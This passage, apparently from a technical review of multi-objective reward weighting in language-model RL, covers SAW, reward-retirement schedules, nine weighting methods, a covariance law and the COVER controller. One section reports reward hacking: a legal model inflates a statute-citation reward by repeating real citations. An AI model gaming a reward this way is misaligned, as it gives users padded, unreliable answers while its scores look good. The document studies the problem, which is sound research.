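| Tool calling, 3B | GDPO | 35.58% | 36.43% | 36.62% |
| Summaries, 1.5B | GRPO | 18.20 | 18.76 | 18.80 |
| Summaries, 1.5B | GDPO | 18.80 | 18.94 | 19.07 |

SAW had the highest score in every row, but its gains in tool calling ranged from 0.08 to 1.04 points. He and colleagues averaged four evaluations of each model, so the results do not show how much separate training runs would differ. The same judge scored the summaries in training and in the final test. The saving in time is clearer, since SAW lengthened a training step by less than 3%, while the gradient rule lengthened it by 159% to 189%.

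The formula assumes that a reward deserves more weight when few answers earn it. If a batch had the same pass rates as the four-answer example, the weights would be 0.17 for structure, 0.30 for faithfulness and 0.52 for speed. Answer A, which is faithful, would score 0.48, and answer B, which is invented but quick, would score 0.70. SAW lets a developer multiply the weights by fixed priorities, and a priority above 1.73 on faithfulness would put A ahead of B again. Adding a constant to a reward also changes its weight, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They tested only tasks with two rewards.

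### Six auxiliary rewards, one at a time

Another option is to remove a reward once it stops helping. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to reason about court cases. They kept rewards tied directly to the final evaluation, such as accuracy, throughout training. Six auxiliary rewards covered tags, JSON structure, citation format, formal style, whether the cited statutes exist, and whether they support the conclusion.

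Only one auxiliary reward is active at a time. The schedule tests the model regularly on held-out cases and switches off the reward when the best score has barely improved over the last four tests. It then restores the best checkpoint from that phase and switches on the next reward.

| Training after the supervised stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7667 |
| Main rewards only | 0.7684 |
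| Main and all six auxiliary rewards together | 0.7671 |
| One auxiliary reward at a time, no rollback | 0.7718 |
| One auxiliary reward at a time, with rollback | 0.7786 |

Adding all six rewards together gave no benefit over the main rewards alone, while the full schedule gained about one point. Part of that gain may come from extra computation, because each rollback resets the step counter and the discarded training does not count towards the budget. In a separate test that started from the original model, five orders of the rewards gave scores between 0.6671 and 0.6735. Changing the order alone moved the score by up to 0.6 points, which makes a one-point gain less impressive.

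The schedule's effect on reward hacking is easier to see. The statute reward is the share of citations that refer to real law. An answer with two real citations and an invented one scores 0.67, and repeating a real citation nine more times raises the score to 0.92. When Hu and colleagues kept this reward on throughout training, the model learned to inflate its score in much the same way.

| Training | Statute reward | Citations per answer | Score for applying the law |
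|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.542 | 3.18 | 0.667 |
| Statute reward always on | 0.934 | 12.46 | 0.669 |
| Statute reward retired by the schedule | 0.761 | 4.27 | 0.681 |

Retiring the reward limited the damage without anyone having to identify the flaw. Counting each statute only once would have removed the incentive to repeat it, but the experiment did not include that fix.

### Nine methods on the same three objectives

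Lu and Jiang, who co-developed dynamic reward weighting, later tested whether any of nine established methods prevents interference. Five of the methods combine rewards: equal fixed weights, the gradient-based weights from 2025, a Lagrangian method, a smooth Tchebycheff method (which concentrates on the objective furthest behind) and PAMA (which chooses weights by solving a small optimisation problem on the rewards).

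The other four work with the objectives' gradients or losses:

- MGDA takes the shortest vector that a weighted average of the gradients can produce. If that vector isn't zero, a small enough step along it improves every objective.
- GradNorm adjusts the weights so that objectives that are learning slowly get larger gradients.
- Nash-MTL uses a bargaining formula that maximises the product of the objectives' predicted gains.
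- FAMO tries to make all the losses fall at similar rates.

MGDA and the 2025 gradient rule can weight objectives in opposite ways. When two gradients are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 0.2, MGDA puts 96% of the weight on the shorter one, so that both objectives improve by the same amount. The 2025 rule shifts weight towards the longer one.

The training data came from MATH-500. Accuracy and clarity were pass-or-fail, and clarity required only a marked final answer and visible steps, such as a numbered list. An answer passed on conciseness if it was shorter than the average of all training answers so far. Lu and Jiang counted a run as interference if one objective fell more than 15% of its range below its peak while another improved.

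On the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine methods lost accuracy in this way, and PAMA never learned the task. MGDA had the largest fall, 42 points, despite the guarantee for a small step. It may have given most of its weight to objectives that the model had already learned, whose gradients were small and noisy. On the instruction-tuned version, every method except PAMA left accuracy below the model's starting level of 48%. On Qwen3-1.7B, seven of the nine methods improved all three objectives. Only equal weighting caused interference, and PAMA again failed to learn.

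The pattern was similar under GRPO and held for some larger models. Under the 2025 gradient rule, accuracy fell from 67% to 51% on Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 31% to 80% on Qwen3-8B. The favourable results reported in 2025 also came from Qwen3-8B.

The angles between the objectives' gradients showed little or no conflict, so gradient conflict does not explain the losses, and methods designed to remove it had little to correct. Lu and Jiang also trained the base Qwen2.5-1.5B on each reward alone to check whether training was simply unstable.

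| Trained on | Final accuracy | Clarity | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0% | 3.0% | 989 |
| Accuracy | 53.5% | 89.3% | 505 |
| Clarity | 13.4% | 94.8% | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 35.9% | 99.2% | 113 |

Training on accuracy alone halved the length of answers and made most of them clear. Adding the other two rewards raised clarity by 10 points and shortened answers by another 392 tokens, but lowered accuracy by nearly 18 points. Accuracy fell 14.1 points from its peak with three rewards and 5.9 points with one. Both falls are somewhat exaggerated, because the peak is the highest score from many tests on only 100 problems and so is partly luck, but the difference between them is substantial.

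### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang derived a rule for which objectives improve in one small update. They start from an idealised step that raises the combined score $s$ under a KL penalty for leaving the old policy $\pi$. By the usual formula for such a penalty, the best new policy is

$$\pi^+(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{\eta s}]} \approx \pi(y)\left[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar{s})\right]$$

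where $\bar{s}$ is the average score and $\eta$ the step size. An answer thus gains probability in proportion to how far its score is above average. Multiplying by the reward for objective $m$ and summing over all answers gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}[r_m] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_m] \approx \eta\,\text{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

averaged over prompts. An objective therefore rises at first order only if answers that do well on it also tend to have a high combined score. For a weighted sum, the covariance is

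$$\text{Cov}(r_m, s) = w_m \text{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j \neq m} w_j\,\text{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

The first term is never negative, so an objective falls only when its conflicts with the others outweigh its own weighted variance. Lu and Jiang also proved that this conclusion still holds with PPO's clipping, as long as the clip removes only a small part of the gradient.

We can apply the law to the four answers, treating them as equally likely. The last row uses a gate that counts structure and speed only for faithful answers. The rows have different scales, so the signs matter more than the sizes.

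| Combined score | Structure | Faithfulness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Faithfulness weight doubled | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Each reward normalised separately | 0.33 | −0.08 | 0.33 |
| Gated on faithfulness | −0.06 | 0.38 | −0.19 |

With equal weights, faithfulness has a variance of 0.25 and a covariance of −0.125 with each of structure and speed, so the three terms sum to zero. Training on this group would therefore improve structure and speed but leave faithfulness unchanged. Doubling the weight on faithfulness reverses this, while normalising each reward separately makes faithfulness fall slightly. The gate raises faithfulness the most, but it lowers speed and slightly worsens structure in this group.

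### What a one-step law cannot predict

The covariances change as soon as the policy does. With the faithfulness weight doubled, the law predicts no first-order change in structure or speed. But repeating the idealised step until the step sizes add up to 2 raises faithfulness from 50% to 88% and structure from 75% to 90%, and lowers speed from 25% to 10%. If the steps continued, the model would eventually give only answer A, which is never fast.

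The measured covariances were also an unreliable sign that an objective would fall. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the "helpfulness" reward counted words up to a cap of 150. Its covariance was negative for 42% of prompts, and it ended 0.04 lower while instruction-following improved. But accuracy on MATH-500 fell from its peak although its covariance was almost never negative. In programming, the pass rate fell from 56.5% to 42.4% as programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, although its covariance was also positive. In summarisation, coverage of the reference text fell from 0.241 to 0.054, although its covariance was negative for only 2% of prompts.

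Lu and Jiang attribute these misses to the law covering only a single step. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a series of small, exact steps with positive covariance would keep raising the objective. The falls must come from something the derivation leaves out. It treats the answers to each prompt as separately adjustable, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update that shortens answers to easy problems may also shorten answers to hard ones. Also, the covariances came from training prompts and the falls from test prompts, and real updates are noisy and not always small.

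### The COVER controller

Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, uses the covariance to adjust the weights. After each batch it computes the covariance between each reward and the advantage that training actually applied, and keeps a moving average $\bar{c}_m$. If this is below a target $c_m^*$, the weight rises:

$$\ln w_m \leftarrow \ln w_m + \eta_w \max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar{c}_m)$$

Here $\eta_w$ sets how fast the weights change. No weight ever decreases, but an objective's share of the total shrinks when another's weight grows. A positive target lets COVER adjust the weights before the covariance turns negative. The table shows the effect of the target for accuracy on the base Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over three runs.

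| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak, in points | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 33% | 35.8% | 14.9 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 35.1% | 16.5 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 38.9% | 12.8 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 38.3% | 11.7 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 43.5% | 10.1 | 189 |

The main result, a final accuracy of 0.435 compared with 0.358, needed the highest target. Conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859, and accuracy was still 10 points below what training on accuracy alone achieved. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that protecting one objective with COVER makes another worse.

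The covariance was normally between 0.05 and 0.16, so it never reached a target of 0.20 or more. With those targets, COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, much like a schedule fixed in advance. With a target of 0.15, COVER could respond to the measurements, but it did not help. The MATH-500 tests did not include a plain schedule ending at 74%, so they don't show whether using the covariance adds anything. On IFEval, fixing the weights at COVER's averages gave lower instruction-following (0.676 against 0.714) but higher helpfulness (0.764 against 0.729), so it was not clearly worse.

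Results elsewhere were mixed. On Qwen3-1.7B, COVER reached 65% accuracy and lost only 4 points from its peak, compared with 20 for equal weights. In programming it raised the final pass rate from 42.4% to 47.5%, again with longer answers, but it did not prevent the collapse in summarisation. On Qwen2.5-7B, only a target of 0.10 reliably reduced the fall, whereas the smaller model needed 0.40. Under GRPO, COVER only matched equal weights on all three small models.

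### Why some models lose accuracy and others do not

To explain the difference between models, Lu and Jiang turned to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. It requires the gradient to stay large until the combined score $V$ is close to its maximum $V^*$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla V\|^2 \geq \mu\,(V^* - V)$$

If $\mu$ is positive, training cannot stall far from the best score. They derived

$$\mu = \frac{1}{2B}\left(\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\, s^* \gamma - 2B\sigma_{\max}\right)$$

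where $p^*$ is the probability of the best answer, $s^*$ its score and $B$ the largest possible score. The factor $\gamma$ is larger when the gradients from an answer's tokens reinforce each other, and $\sigma_{\max}$ measures how strongly the model's outputs can react to its parameters. On this account, a model that already gives good answers a fair probability can keep improving, while another may stall at a solution that satisfies only the easy objectives.

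The condition is too strict to describe real training. For a 100-token answer and scores of at most 1, the formula makes $\mu$ positive only if the single best answer has a probability above one sixth. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. The proof also applies the bound for one token's gradient to the whole answer, so the true requirement is even stricter. Lu and Jiang did not calculate $\mu$ for any model because it would take too much compute. They also note that a good value of $\mu$ would not prevent interference, since the combined score can rise while one objective falls.

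A simpler explanation is that the models that lost accuracy may have stopped writing out the reasoning they needed. Four of the five larger models ended with answers of about 100 tokens, and all four lost accuracy. Qwen3-8B still wrote about 650 tokens and became more accurate. On Qwen3-1.7B, the only method that interfered was the one whose answers had shrunk to about 210 tokens. This doesn't explain why the Qwen3 models kept more of their reasoning. The conciseness reward favoured shorter answers throughout training, because its threshold fell as the answers became shorter. A fixed length budget would test this explanation, but none of the MATH-500 runs used one.
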